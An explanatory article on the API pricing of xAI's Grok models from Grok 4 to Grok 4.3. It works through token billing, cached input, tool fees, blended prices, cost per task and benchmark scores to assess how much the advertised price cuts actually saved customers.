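# Grok 4.3 API price cuts and xAI's cost-efficiency strategy

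## How access to an AI model is priced

On April 30, 2026, the AI company xAI released its language model Grok 4.3 to software developers. It charged $1.25 per million tokens of text sent to the model and $2.50 per million tokens the model generated, according to *Grok 4.3*, a page by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. The input price was about 40% lower than that of the previous model, Grok 4.20, and the output price was about 60% lower. xAI marketed Grok 4.3 on speed and cost rather than top performance. How much a customer saved also depends on several factors besides these two prices.

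Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought it on February 2, 2026, in a deal that Gerut (2026) called unconventional in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, and xAI has been a SpaceX subsidiary since. Musk revealed the name SpaceXAI in May, and the company adopted it on July 6 (Engadget, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). On October 4, a user of the social network X suggested renaming the company SpaceXSI, and Musk agreed. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) linked the change to President Trump's push for the term "super intelligence". The company's X account switched to the name SpaceX Super Intelligence on October 10. Developers still send their requests to a web address that contains the original name.

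### Tokens and the bill for one request

Developers reach a model through an API, a paid connection that lets their software send requests and receive answers. The provider measures usage in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. Artificial Analysis estimates that a million tokens fill about 1,500 A4 pages. Models split text into tokens differently, and prices generally refer to each model's own tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*. The same document can therefore come to more billable tokens with one model than with another.

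Providers charge separate rates for the two directions, a practice that *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) treats as standard for commercial APIs. The input price covers what the developer sends and the output price what the model generates. Written as a pair, with input first, Grok 4.3's prices are $1.25/$2.50. Both are list prices, meaning the published rates before discounts, surcharges and fees. The bill for a request is then

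cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + fees

The standard job in this section is a request with 100,000 input tokens (about 150 pages) and 20,000 output tokens. At $1.25 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, the input costs $0.125 and the output $0.05, for a total of $0.175. Input makes up 71% of the bill, even though each input token costs half as much as an output token, because the job has five times as many input tokens.

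Many current models generate reasoning tokens to work towards an answer before giving it. Providers bill these tokens as output, so much of the output may never reach a reader. *Artificial Effort* (2026) therefore counts both reasoning and answer tokens as output in its cost formula. If 15,000 of the 20,000 output tokens in the standard job are reasoning, the developer still pays $0.05 for output but gets an answer of only 5,000 tokens. That is $10 per million answer tokens, four times the list price.

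Developers have some control over this because they can set Grok 4.3's reasoning to none, low, medium or high, according to xAI's documentation page, *Grok 4.3*. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured how such settings affect cost by running eight models from other companies on the same tasks at different effort levels. They compared costs only on tasks that a model had solved at every level, so the extra effort did not improve its success rate. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On a set of software-engineering tasks, the average cost for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Nearly half of the increase came from input, because the model made about twice as many calls per task at higher effort, and each call resent the growing history of the work, which was charged again.

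Turning reasoning off does not always save money either. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, averaged 21.5 calls per task without reasoning and 5.4 at low reasoning effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much without reasoning.

Developers know the price per token in advance, but the number of tokens varies between calls even when every setting is fixed, so they can't know exactly what a call will cost. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) ran each of 30 competition mathematics problems five times on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at the default effort setting. The median call cost about 4 cents and the most expensive cost 53 cents.

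### Cached input, long requests and tools

Software often sends the same text repeatedly, such as a set of instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation. Providers can store this text and bill it at a lower rate, as cached input. SpaceXSI's *Key Information*, xAI's price list as updated on October 10, 2026, lists cached input for Grok 4.3 at $0.20 per million tokens, less than a sixth of the ordinary input price. If 80,000 of the 100,000 input tokens in the standard job came from the cache, the bill would fall from $0.175 to $0.091.

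A real usage record shows the arithmetic at work. Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent*, a documentation page for another xAI model with the same rates, includes a request with 11,014 input tokens, of which 8,448 were cached, and 3,159 output tokens. The formula has to split the input in two:

2,566 × $1.25 + 8,448 × $0.20 + 3,159 × $2.50, all divided by 1,000,000 = $0.0127946

That matches the recorded charge exactly. Without the cache discount, the request would have cost about $0.0217, so caching cut the bill by 41%.

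xAI doubles Grok 4.3's rates once the text a developer sends reaches 200,000 tokens, and the higher rates apply to every token in the request, not only to those past the threshold. A request with 199,999 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs about $0.30, while one more input token raises the cost to about $0.60. Other providers have similar thresholds. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a comparison of models on legal documents, lists higher rates for Google's Gemini Pro above 200,000 input tokens. Developers who work with long documents can save money by splitting a request into parts just below the threshold, if the task can be done in parts.

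xAI charges for tool use on top of tokens. Web searches cost $5 per 1,000, so ten searches would add $0.05 to the standard job, as much as all its output tokens cost. Searches of X can cost far more because xAI charges $5 per 1,000 posts fetched. A search that returns 50 posts costs $0.25, more than all the tokens in the standard job. The model determines how many searches to run, which makes this part of the bill hard to forecast too. Customers can also pay double the token rates to have their requests handled ahead of others.

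### Blended prices

Having two prices per model makes comparison awkward, so analysts often combine them into a blended price, which is the average of the input and output prices weighted by an assumed mix of tokens. *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses blended prices to choose between models, on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict the length of an answer, while the rough ratio of input to output is easier to estimate.

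The blended price depends a good deal on the assumed mix of input and output tokens. Grok 4.3's blended price is $1.875 per million tokens with equal amounts of input and output (1:1), and about $1.56 with three parts input to one part output (3:1). The mix can also change which model is cheaper. A hypothetical rival charging $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.50 per million output tokens would cost $2.15 at 1:1, more than Grok 4.3, but about $1.48 at 3:1, which is less.

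Artificial Analysis now includes cached input in its blended price, assuming seven parts cached input, two parts ordinary input and one part output. On that mix Grok 4.3 comes to $0.64. The firm's page for the model still uses the 3:1 mix to sort models into price classes, which places Grok 4.3 in the class above $1. At $0.64 it would fall in the class below. A blended price is more useful the closer its mix is to the buyer's own traffic, and it is nearly meaningless when quoted without the mix.

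### Cost per task

The prices so far are per token, but customers want finished work. The cost per task is the total charge for completing one piece of work, and it depends on both the number of tokens a model uses and the price of each. Artificial Analysis publishes an average cost per task for its own collection of tests, and notes that models with longer answers or more reasoning cost more per task even at identical token prices. It also publishes what it pays to run a model through the whole collection.

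These measures can give conflicting results. In an invented example, a model called Wordy charges $1/$2 and one called Terse charges $2/$6. A tester gives each model 900 short questions with 5,000 input tokens each and 100 long assignments with 20,000 input tokens each.

| | Wordy | Terse |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $1/$2 | $2/$6 |
| Output tokens per short question | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Cost of a short question | $0.010 | $0.022 |
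| Output tokens per long assignment | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of a long assignment | $0.140 | $0.100 |
| Cost to run all 1,000 items | $23.00 | $29.80 |
| Cost per task, both kinds weighted equally | $0.075 | $0.061 |

Wordy has the lower list price and is cheaper to run on the whole suite, because short questions account for most of the total. Terse is cheaper per task when short questions and long assignments count equally. Wordy would cost 40% more than Terse for a customer with only long assignments, and less than half as much for one with only short questions.

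Such reversals are common in practice. Moon cites research by Chen and colleagues, who compared models across many tasks and found that ranking them by actual cost contradicted the ranking by list price in about a third of 336 comparisons. They traced this to differences in how much the models reasoned and, in longer jobs, to extra calls and accumulated context. Failures widen the gap further because customers also pay for wrong answers. Moon therefore divides the total bill by the number of correct answers, so the result includes what customers spend on a cheap model's failures.

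### The Intelligence Index and the Pareto frontier

A cost figure means little without a measure of quality. Discussions of Grok's prices often use the Intelligence Index, a single score computed by Artificial Analysis. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In one test, models change the code of open-source projects; in another, they answer 3,000 factual questions and are penalized for invented answers. The tests are mostly text and mostly in English, and the firm cautions that the score may not apply directly to every use.

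Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis replaces a test with a harder one when models come so close to full marks that it no longer separates them. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes three such replacements in version 4.0, which averages ten tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored about 97% on one of the discarded tests, a mathematics competition, and scored under 12% on one of the new ones, a set of research-level physics problems. In a plain average of ten tests, that swap alone would lower the same model's score by more than eight points. GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with a score of 51.

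The tests changed again after that. Of the nine that Artificial Analysis listed for version 4.1.1, only four have counterparts in version 5.0.1, each under a new name or version number. A score of 50 from early 2026 therefore measures something different from a score of 50 from the end of the year, and the cost of running the index also changes with its tests. The firm tracks trends over time with a separate measure, called the Progress Index in its *AI Trends*, which estimates general capability from results across the firm's tests.

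A buyer who knows each model's score and cost can rule out any model that a cheaper one matches or beats. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier. For example, four models might score 40 at $0.10 per task, 50 at $0.30, 45 at $0.40 and 60 at $1.00. The model that scores 45 is off the frontier because the one that scores 50 costs less. The other three are on it, including the weakest, because no cheaper model matches their scores. A company can therefore move a model onto the frontier by cutting its price, without improving the model.

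Which model on the frontier to buy depends on the task and the cost of a mistake. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* argues that small and mid-size models match the best ones on simple jobs such as sorting messages or extracting data, and fall behind mainly on multi-step reasoning, ambiguous requests and specialist subjects. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that on difficult mathematics questions, reasoning models were worth their extra cost once a wrong answer cost the user more than $0.20.

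Which models are on the frontier also depends on how cost is measured. If Wordy and Terse had the same score, a chart of score against list price would show Wordy on the frontier and Terse off it. A chart of score against cost per task, with both kinds of work weighted equally, would reverse their positions.

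## xAI's prices before Grok 4.3, July 2025 to March 2026

xAI began competing on price about eight months before it released Grok 4.3, and it began at the cheap end of its range. Between August and November 2025 it brought out three fast models whose input price was a fifteenth of what it charged for its best model, Grok 4. Grok 4 itself had launched at a higher price than comparable models from Google and OpenAI, and xAI did not offer a cheaper top model until March 2026.

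### Grok 4 at $3/$15

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Its announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), called it "the most intelligent model in the world" and described the resources behind it: a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors and more than ten times as much computing power as in earlier training of the same kind. For developers, xAI listed the model's abilities, its security certifications and its context window (the most text a model can handle in one request) of 256,000 tokens. It made no argument about cost. One of its charts plotted accuracy against the computing power spent on training.

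Grok 4 cost $3/$15 per million input/output tokens. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called this competitive, since Anthropic charged the same for Claude Sonnet 4. Other rivals were cheaper. OODA Loop's *xAI gave us early access to Grok 4*, which reprints an assessment by Artificial Analysis, lists $2/$8 for OpenAI's o3, after a recent price cut, and $1.25/$10 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The standard job of 100,000 input and 20,000 output tokens cost $0.60 on Grok 4, $0.36 on o3 and about $0.33 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

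xAI had some grounds for charging more. Grok 4 scored 73 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, ahead of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 70 each, and Artificial Analysis ranked an xAI model first for the first time. The $3/$15 price was also nothing new for xAI, which already charged it for Grok 3.

Two features could raise the bill further. Above 128,000 input tokens, half of the context window, the price doubled to $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. A request with 150,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens therefore cost $1.50 instead of $0.75. Developers also had to pay $15 per million tokens for Grok 4's reasoning, which, as Willison noted, they could not turn off or read.

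### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, the first of its cheap models, on August 28, 2025. *Grok Code Fast 1* (2025) describes the model as "speedy and economical" and aims it at coding agents, programs that write software by repeatedly reading files, making changes and running tests. xAI's engineers had found existing models frustratingly slow for this work, so they built a new one from scratch. It cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, and was free for a limited time through coding tools including GitHub Copilot and Cursor. This time xAI published a chart of speed against output price.

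Cached input mattered more than usual for this model because coding agents resend so much text. xAI charged $0.02 per million cached tokens, a 90% discount, and reported that more than 90% of input regularly came from the cache in its partners' tools. If 90,000 of the standard job's 100,000 input tokens came from the cache, the input cost less than half a cent and the whole job about $0.034. Grok 4's cached rate was $0.75 per million, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk introduced Grok 4 last night* (2025), so the same job with the same share cached cost about $0.40 on Grok 4.

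xAI did not present the model as a match for the best. It reported a score of 70.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, using its own test setup, and recommended the model for common, everyday programming. The context window was the same size as Grok 4's, 256,000 tokens, according to There's AI For That's *Grok Code Fast 1*, an entry in a directory of AI tools.

### Grok 4 Fast and the 98% claim

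Three weeks later, on September 19, xAI extended low prices to general work with Grok 4 Fast, which cost $0.20/$0.50, with cached input at $0.05. The announcement, *Grok 4 Fast* (2025), was subtitled "Pushing the Frontier of Cost-Efficient Intelligence". Willison found the model cheaper than the small models GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was also cheaper than Grok Code Fast 1 for most jobs. If both models used the same number of tokens, Grok Code Fast 1 cost less only when a request had more than about 33 cached input tokens per output token.

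The context window grew to 2 million tokens. Prices again doubled once a request reached 128,000 tokens, to $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.00 per million output tokens. At the higher rate, filling the window cost $0.80, compared with about $1.54 for Grok 4's window, which was about an eighth the size.

xAI said that Grok 4 Fast performed comparably to Grok 4 while using 40% fewer reasoning tokens on average, and that this, together with the lower price per token, cut the price of the same performance by 98%. The two savings differ greatly in size. Grok 4 Fast's output price was one thirtieth of Grok 4's, so output that cost $1.00 on Grok 4 cost 3.3 cents at the new rate. If the output was also 40% shorter, it cost 2 cents, which is the 98% reduction. The lower price would have produced a 97% reduction without any change in the length of the reasoning.

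The 98% figure is closer to the fall in output costs than to the fall in a developer's whole bill, because the input price fell by 93% and shorter reasoning doesn't reduce the text a developer sends. The charge for the standard job fell by 95%, from $0.60 to $0.03. If 15,000 of the 20,000 output tokens were reasoning, using 40% fewer of them would have saved another $0.003. The same 6,000 tokens would have cost $0.09 at Grok 4's price. At the lower output price, shorter reasoning helped customers more by increasing speed than by saving money.

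Artificial Analysis's measurements support the claim about token use. According to TechTalks' *xAI’s Grok 4 Fast delivers top-tier AI performance* (2025), Grok 4 Fast used 61 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, 49% fewer than Grok 4's 120 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 93 million. If all of these were output tokens, Grok 4's would have cost $1,800 at list price. Grok 4 Fast's would have cost $915 at Grok 4's price, but about $31 at its own.

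The claim that Grok 4 Fast matched Grok 4 at a 98% lower price holds up on some tests, but the model was weaker on the most difficult questions. In xAI's own results, it was slightly ahead of Grok 4 on two mathematics competitions and a coding test, and slightly behind on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It was further behind on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions that xAI had used to showcase Grok 4 in July, scoring 20.0% against Grok 4's 25.4%.

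Grok 4 Fast was a real bargain for most others. It scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, which TechTalks put in the same tier as Gemini 2.5 Pro, at roughly a twenty-fifth of the price. The index's scale had evidently changed since July, when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70. xAI credited reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for good ones. TechTalks suggested that xAI may have rewarded short reasoning as well as correct answers. VentureBeat's *What to know about Grok 4 Fast for enterprise use cases* interpreted the release as a bet that efficiency would matter as much as model size.

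### Grok 4.1 Fast and the cost of tools

xAI kept the price at $0.20/$0.50 when it replaced Grok 4 Fast's place at the front of the cheap line with Grok 4.1 Fast on November 19, 2025. The context window stayed at 2 million tokens. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Fast and Agent Tools API* (2025), the company sold the new model mainly on its use of tools, such as web search and running code, and argued that agents needed this ability without losing speed or paying more. VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate* (2025) described it as xAI's flagship model for businesses, although Grok 4 was still on sale at fifteen times the input price.

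xAI cut its tool prices but left token prices unchanged. Its *Release Notes* (2026) record a reduction of up to 50%, to no more than $5 per 1,000 successful calls. Tokens were so cheap that the tool fee could easily be the larger part of a bill. One call at $5 per 1,000 cost as much as 10,000 output tokens. For a standard job with ten searches, halving the fee from $10 per 1,000 would have lowered the total from $0.13 to $0.08, a saving larger than the $0.03 charged for tokens.

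xAI also published average costs per task beside its scores. On Research-Eval, a test of web research by the AI company Reka, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 63.9 at $0.046 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 45.5 at $0.107 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41.2 at $0.065. On another research test, FRAMES, the three models were close together in quality, at 87.6, 86.0 and 85.0, and the costs were $0.048, $0.058 and $0.078.

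xAI made these comparisons itself, on tests it chose, and its widest lead came on an internal test of searching X, its sister platform. Even on these tests, Grok 4.1 Fast cost only 17% less per task than GPT-5 on FRAMES and 29% less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Research-Eval. These savings on search-heavy work were much smaller than the 98% claim would suggest.

### Grok 4.20 and the range in April 2026

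xAI's top model price stayed at $3/$15 for eight months, until the company brought Grok 4.20 to the API on March 10, 2026. OpenRouter's *Grok 4.20* (2026), a listing on a marketplace for AI models, describes it as xAI's newest flagship, priced at $2/$6 with a context window of 2 million tokens. The percentages that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported for the next cut, to Grok 4.3's $1.25/$2.50, imply the same starting price. xAI later lowered Grok 4.20 to $1.25/$2.50 too, so xAI's current documentation page, *Grok 4.20*, no longer shows the launch price.

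Compared with Grok 4, the input price fell by 33% and the output price by 60%. The cost of the standard job fell from $0.60 to $0.32, or 47%, and almost two thirds of that saving came from the lower output price. The saving was larger for jobs with long answers or a lot of reasoning and smaller for jobs that were mostly input.

xAI's description of Grok 4.20 stressed speed, tool use and a low rate of invented answers. The claim to be the most intelligent model was gone, and the test results explain why. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported a score of 48 on the Intelligence Index, six points above Grok 4 but nine below the leaders, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The claim about invented answers had better support. According to gu-log's *Grok 4.20 Is Here* (2026), a blog post on Artificial Analysis's results, the model admitted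 ignorance instead of making something up on 78% of the questions it could not answer, the best result the firm had recorded.

The same post puts the cost of running the index on Grok 4.20 with reasoning on at $484, about 70% less than on Grok 4. Lower prices explain only part of the drop, because neither rate fell by more than 60%. If Artificial Analysis paid list price without cache discounts, Grok 4.20 must also have used at least a quarter fewer tokens. Shorter reasoning therefore reduced the bill noticeably, whereas with Grok 4 Fast the price cut was so large that using fewer tokens could save little more.

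| Model | API release | List price | Context window (tokens) | Standard job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | $3/$15 | 256,000 | $0.60 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 28, 2025 | $0.20/$1.50 | 256,000 | $0.05 |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 19, 2025 | $0.20/$0.50 | 2 million | $0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 19, 2025 | $0.20/$0.50 | 2 million | $0.03 |
| Grok 4.20 | March 10, 2026 | $2/$6 | 2 million | $0.32 |

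Grok 4 remained on sale alongside its successor, Grok 4.20. Sim, a platform for building AI agents, still listed Grok 4 at $3 per million input tokens. Grok 4.20 scored higher and cost less to run, so Grok 4 was no longer on the Pareto frontier.

The practical choice in April 2026 was between Grok 4.20 and the Fast models, which cost a tenth as much for input and a twelfth as much for output. Grok 4.20 scored nine points higher than Grok 4.1 Fast on the Intelligence Index, but gu-log reports that the two were roughly level on GDPval-AA, which tests models as agents on real-world work tasks. Developers with that kind of work had little reason to pay for Grok 4.20 while the Fast models were on sale, which they were until May.

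## The Grok 4.3 launch and what the price cut was worth

Grok 4.3 replaced Grok 4.20 as xAI's top model after about seven weeks. Subscribers to xAI's chatbot could try it first. TechSifted (2026), a technology blog, dates the beta to April 17 and advises readers considering the $300-a-month SuperGrok Heavy plan to wait for the full rollout. VentureBeat's *xAI launches Grok 4.3 at an aggressively low price* (2026) describes an April beta on two cheaper plans, SuperGrok at $30 a month and X's Premium+ at $40, so xAI may have widened access during the month.

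Developers got access to the model through the API on April 30, and press coverage began on May 1. The Tech Outlook's *Grok 4.3 now live on the xAI API* reported that the model was also available through OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway, which pass requests on to many companies' models. On the same day, xAI began including the exact cost of each request in the API response, according to its release notes, so customers could check their savings on each call.

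### How xAI presented the model

Eric Jiang, a developer at xAI, said the company had built Grok 4.3 for developers and businesses, and he emphasized its speed, low cost and tool calls, according to The Decoder's *xAI drops Grok 4.3 with steep price cuts*. The model could search the web, X and files and run Python code on its own, and it could produce spreadsheets, PDFs and slide decks. In June, Jiang co-wrote *Introducing Grok on Amazon Bedrock*, a post for customers of Amazon's cloud service, which added token efficiency as a reason to use the model for large volumes of work.

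xAI also recommended that all developers move to Grok 4.3, which it called its "most intelligent and fastest model". This was a smaller claim than the one it had made for Grok 4, which it had compared with every model in the world. The first half holds up, since Grok 4.3 scored higher on the Intelligence Index than any earlier Grok model on the same version of the test.

The second half depends on how speed is measured. The Decoder reported 100 tokens per second at launch. Artificial Analysis later measured 76 at the highest reasoning setting, while its page for the previous model, *Grok 4.20 0309 v2 (Reasoning)*, lists about 118. The comparison is rough because speeds change with the load on a provider's computers, but it does not support "fastest". Grok 4.3 did better on time per task, which also depends on how much a model writes. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Grok 4.3's average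 at 1.5 minutes, the shortest among the leading models it compared.

Grok 4.3's context window was 1 million tokens, half the size of Grok 4.20's. Probably few customers missed the extra capacity, since filling even the smaller window cost $2.50 in input tokens alone.

### The price list

VentureBeat's article gives these charges at launch:

| Charge | Price |
|---|---|
| Input | $1.25 per million tokens |
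| Cached input | $0.20 per million tokens |
| Output, including reasoning | $2.50 per million tokens |
| Long requests (200,000 input tokens or more) | Double the token rates |
| Web search or code execution | $5 per 1,000 calls |
| Search of attached files | $10 per 1,000 calls |
| Request blocked before generation | $0.05 |

Most of this still applied in October, but by then xAI charged $5 per 1,000 calls to search attached files, half the launch price, and $2.50 to search a customer's stored document collections. When the model uses a tool that another company hosts, xAI charges only for the tokens.

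OpenRouter's listing, *xAI* (2026), applies the higher rate for long requests to those with more than 200,000 tokens in total, whereas xAI counts only the prompt towards that threshold. This difference could mislead a buyer. A request with 190,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs about $0.29 under xAI's rule, but would cost about $0.58 if output also counted.

Amazon has sold Grok 4.3 since June 15 at the same token prices as xAI. Amazon's documentation page for Grok 4.3 also lists a "Flex" rate, at half the standard price, for work that can wait. The standard job costs just under 9 cents at that rate. Amazon charges 75% extra for priority, compared with 100% at xAI. Customers using Amazon's cloud region for US government work pay 20% more for every token.

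The charge for blocked requests attracted attention because customers pay it without getting an answer. VentureBeat suggested it might set a precedent for the industry. The charge applies when xAI's filters catch a violation of the usage rules before the model generates anything. If the system finds the violation only after generation, the customer pays the usual price for the generated response.

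The fee may well be older than Grok 4.3. VentureBeat grouped it with cached input and tool fees as something xAI had introduced, but xAI had offered cached input since May 2025 and had cut its tool prices in November 2025. The company's price list gives the fee as a general rule, separate from individual model prices. xAI's release notes go back to November 2024 but have no entry for the fee, so they do not show when it began.

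The five-cent fee for a blocked request is large compared with the price of a short one. A chat message with 1,000 input tokens and a 500-token reply costs a quarter of a cent on Grok 4.3, a twentieth of the fee. If xAI blocked one such message in every 20, the fee would slightly exceed the combined price of the other 19. The fee matters much less for long documents, because it is under a third of the price of the standard job, and businesses that process contracts or accounts have little reason to trigger it.

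### The saving on the same number of tokens

The widely reported cuts of 40% for input and 60% for output are rounded. Compared with Grok 4.20's launch prices, the input price fell from $2.00 to $1.25, or 37.5%, and the output price fell from $6.00 to $2.50, or 58.3%. Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) uses the rounded percentages in its headline and the exact ones further down.

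With usage unchanged, customers' token bills fell by between 37.5%, for a bill that was all ordinary input, and 58.3%, for one that was all output, so no customer's bill fell by 60%. The cost of the standard job fell 45%, from $0.32 to $0.175. Input accounted for $0.075 of that saving and output for $0.07.

Early customers sent much more input than the standard job includes. OpenRouter's listing from around the launch shows one day's traffic as 1.38 billion input tokens, 94.4 million reasoning tokens and 13.2 million answer tokens, or about 13 input tokens for every output token. At list price, without cache discounts, those tokens cost about $1,990 on Grok 4.3, compared with about $3,410 at Grok 4.20's launch price. The saving is 41%, close to the bottom of the possible range, because the larger price cut was on output tokens, which customers used much less than input tokens.

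Tool fees reduced the saving further because xAI did not also cut the price of a web search. With ten searches at half a cent each, the standard job fell from $0.37 to $0.225, or 39%. With 50 searches, it fell from $0.57 to $0.425, or 25%. A company that used Grok mainly for web research therefore saved much less than the headline cut.

### Why the Intelligence Index cost only 20% less to run

These calculations assume that the new model uses the same number of tokens as the old one, but it did not in Artificial Analysis's test. The firm paid $395 to run the Intelligence Index on Grok 4.3, around 20% less than on the updated version of Grok 4.20 from April 7, which implies that the earlier run cost about $494.

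Part of the missing saving came from longer output. Grok 4.3 generated about 44% more output tokens on the tests than its predecessor. The count includes reasoning even when a provider keeps the text hidden, according to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. Spending on output, relative to Grok 4.20, was therefore

1.44 × $2.50 ÷ $6.00 = 0.60

The charge for output still fell by 40%. Jiang's argument about token efficiency needs some qualification, because Artificial Analysis found Grok 4.3 less wordy than other leading models but wordier than the model it replaced.

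Longer output can't account for the whole difference. If Grok 4.3 had used as much input as Grok 4.20, spending on input would have fallen by 37.5% and spending on output by 40%. The total would therefore have fallen by between 37.5% and 40%, to between $296 and $309. Artificial Analysis paid about $85 to $100 more than that, so either input use or some other charge must have risen.

The standard job gives a sense of the size of the increase:

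| Model and token use | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100,000 | 20,000 | $0.320 | |
| Grok 4.3, same use | 100,000 | 20,000 | $0.175 | −45% |
| Grok 4.3, 44% more output | 100,000 | 28,800 | $0.197 | −38% |
| Grok 4.3, 44% more output and 47% more input | 147,000 | 28,800 | $0.256 | −20% |

The last row is the calculated increase in input that would reduce the saving on this job to 20%. For the index, the increase depends on how much of the old bill was input. If input was half the bill, Grok 4.3 must have used about 60% more input. Even if input was nearly all of the bill, the increase must have been about 28%.

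Extra steps are one plausible cause. Sun and colleagues found, with other companies' models, that extra steps add input as well as output when a model works as an agent. Grok 4.3 made its largest gain on a test of agents. More of its requests may also have passed 200,000 input tokens and been charged at double rates.

A change in caching is less likely to be the cause, because Artificial Analysis did not include cached input in its cost figures until the version of the index it announced on June 16. The cause of the extra cost is unknown, because the text of the firm's launch report does not divide the $395 between input and output or give the number of steps.

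A developer deciding whether to switch in May could use the two percentages as a rough guide. The 45% figure applied to fixed tasks, such as sorting messages or extracting dates from contracts, where a new model has little room to do extra work. The 20% figure was a better guide for open-ended tasks, where the model decides how long to continue.

### What improved over Grok 4.20

Customers who paid for the extra tokens got a better model for most purposes. Grok 4.3 scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, four points more than the April version of Grok 4.20, at a lower total cost.

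The biggest change was on GDPval-AA, which tests models as agents on office work and similar tasks. It uses Elo ratings, best known from chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Grok 4.3 scored 1500, up from 1179 for Grok 4.20. Under the standard formula, that 321-point gap means Grok 4.3's work should win about 86% of direct comparisons with Grok 4.20's. The gain gave businesses a reason to choose xAI's top model over its Fast models, which Grok 4.20 had not given them.

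Results on factual questions were mixed. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, Grok 4.3's accuracy rose by eight points, but its non-hallucination rate, which measures how often a model avoids a false answer when it doesn't have the right one, fell by eight points. The two changes don't cancel out, because accuracy is measured over all questions and the non-hallucination rate only over those the model didn't answer correctly.

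If a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and gives false answers to 20% of the other 70, it gives 14 false answers. If it later answers 38 correctly and gives false answers to 28% of the other 62, it gives about 17. The user gets eight more correct answers and about three more false ones, and sees "I don't know" less often. That is an improvement for someone who checks the answers, but not where a false answer does more harm than a missing one. Grok 4.20 kept first place on the non-hallucination measure.

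xAI's claims about tool use and instruction following rested on weaker evidence than the gain in office work. Grok 4.3 gained five points on a simulation of telecom customer support, reaching 98%, which left almost no room for a better model to stand out. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, it scored 81%, the same as Grok 4.20. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench from the index in June because it no longer separated the best models, and replaced the telecom test with a harder one about banking.

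Tests by other firms suggest that Grok 4.3 is a more specialized model. Vals AI, which tests models on professional work, found that it gained 25 points over Grok 4.20 in legal reasoning, according to VentureBeat, but scored only 11% on a test of mathematical proofs. Andon Labs, which has models run a simulated vending-machine business, called Grok 4.3 a "big regression". The model slept for several simulated days in a row when it should have been acting.

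### Reasoning effort and the bill

VentureBeat suggested that "always-on reasoning" might explain both the gains in law and the idle days in the simulation. OpenRouter's launch listing also described reasoning as always active, with no way to turn it off or set its level. If so, customers had to pay for reasoning on every request, as with Grok 4.

Later sources contradict that description. Dataconomy's *Grok 4.3 (Non-reasoning)* (2026) carries Artificial Analysis's results for the model without reasoning, updated on May 8. A later copy of OpenRouter's listing, also titled *xAI* (2026), and xAI's own page for the model both list four reasoning levels: none, low, medium and high. xAI may have added the setting in the first week, or the launch descriptions may have been wrong.

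Confusion over whether reasoning could be turned off continued after the launch. Amazon's page describes reasoning as "always active rather than optional" but then explains that the setting "none" disables it. On July 8, xAI rewrote its general reasoning guide for Grok 4.5, which cannot run without reasoning, and removed "none", according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes (July 2025)* (2026). A developer who read only the guide after that date could easily have missed that Grok 4.3 still had the option.

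All four reasoning levels have the same price per token, so the setting affects the bill only by changing the number of tokens used. If 15,000 of the standard job's 20,000 output tokens are reasoning, they cost $0.0375. Turning reasoning off would cut the job from $0.175 to $0.1375, or 21%, if the answer stayed the same length and the model needed no extra calls. The same reasoning cost $0.09 at Grok 4.20's launch price, so the price cut saved $0.0525 on those tokens, more than turning reasoning off would save now.

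On OpenRouter, the early traffic contained seven reasoning tokens for every answer token. Customers paid for both, so a million answer tokens cost about $20, eight times the list price. Reasoning still made up only about 12% of the total charge at list price, because most of the charge was for input. Caching makes input cheaper and so raises reasoning's share, which would have been 43% if all the input had come from the cache. Reasoning effort therefore affects the bill most for customers who already cache much of their input.

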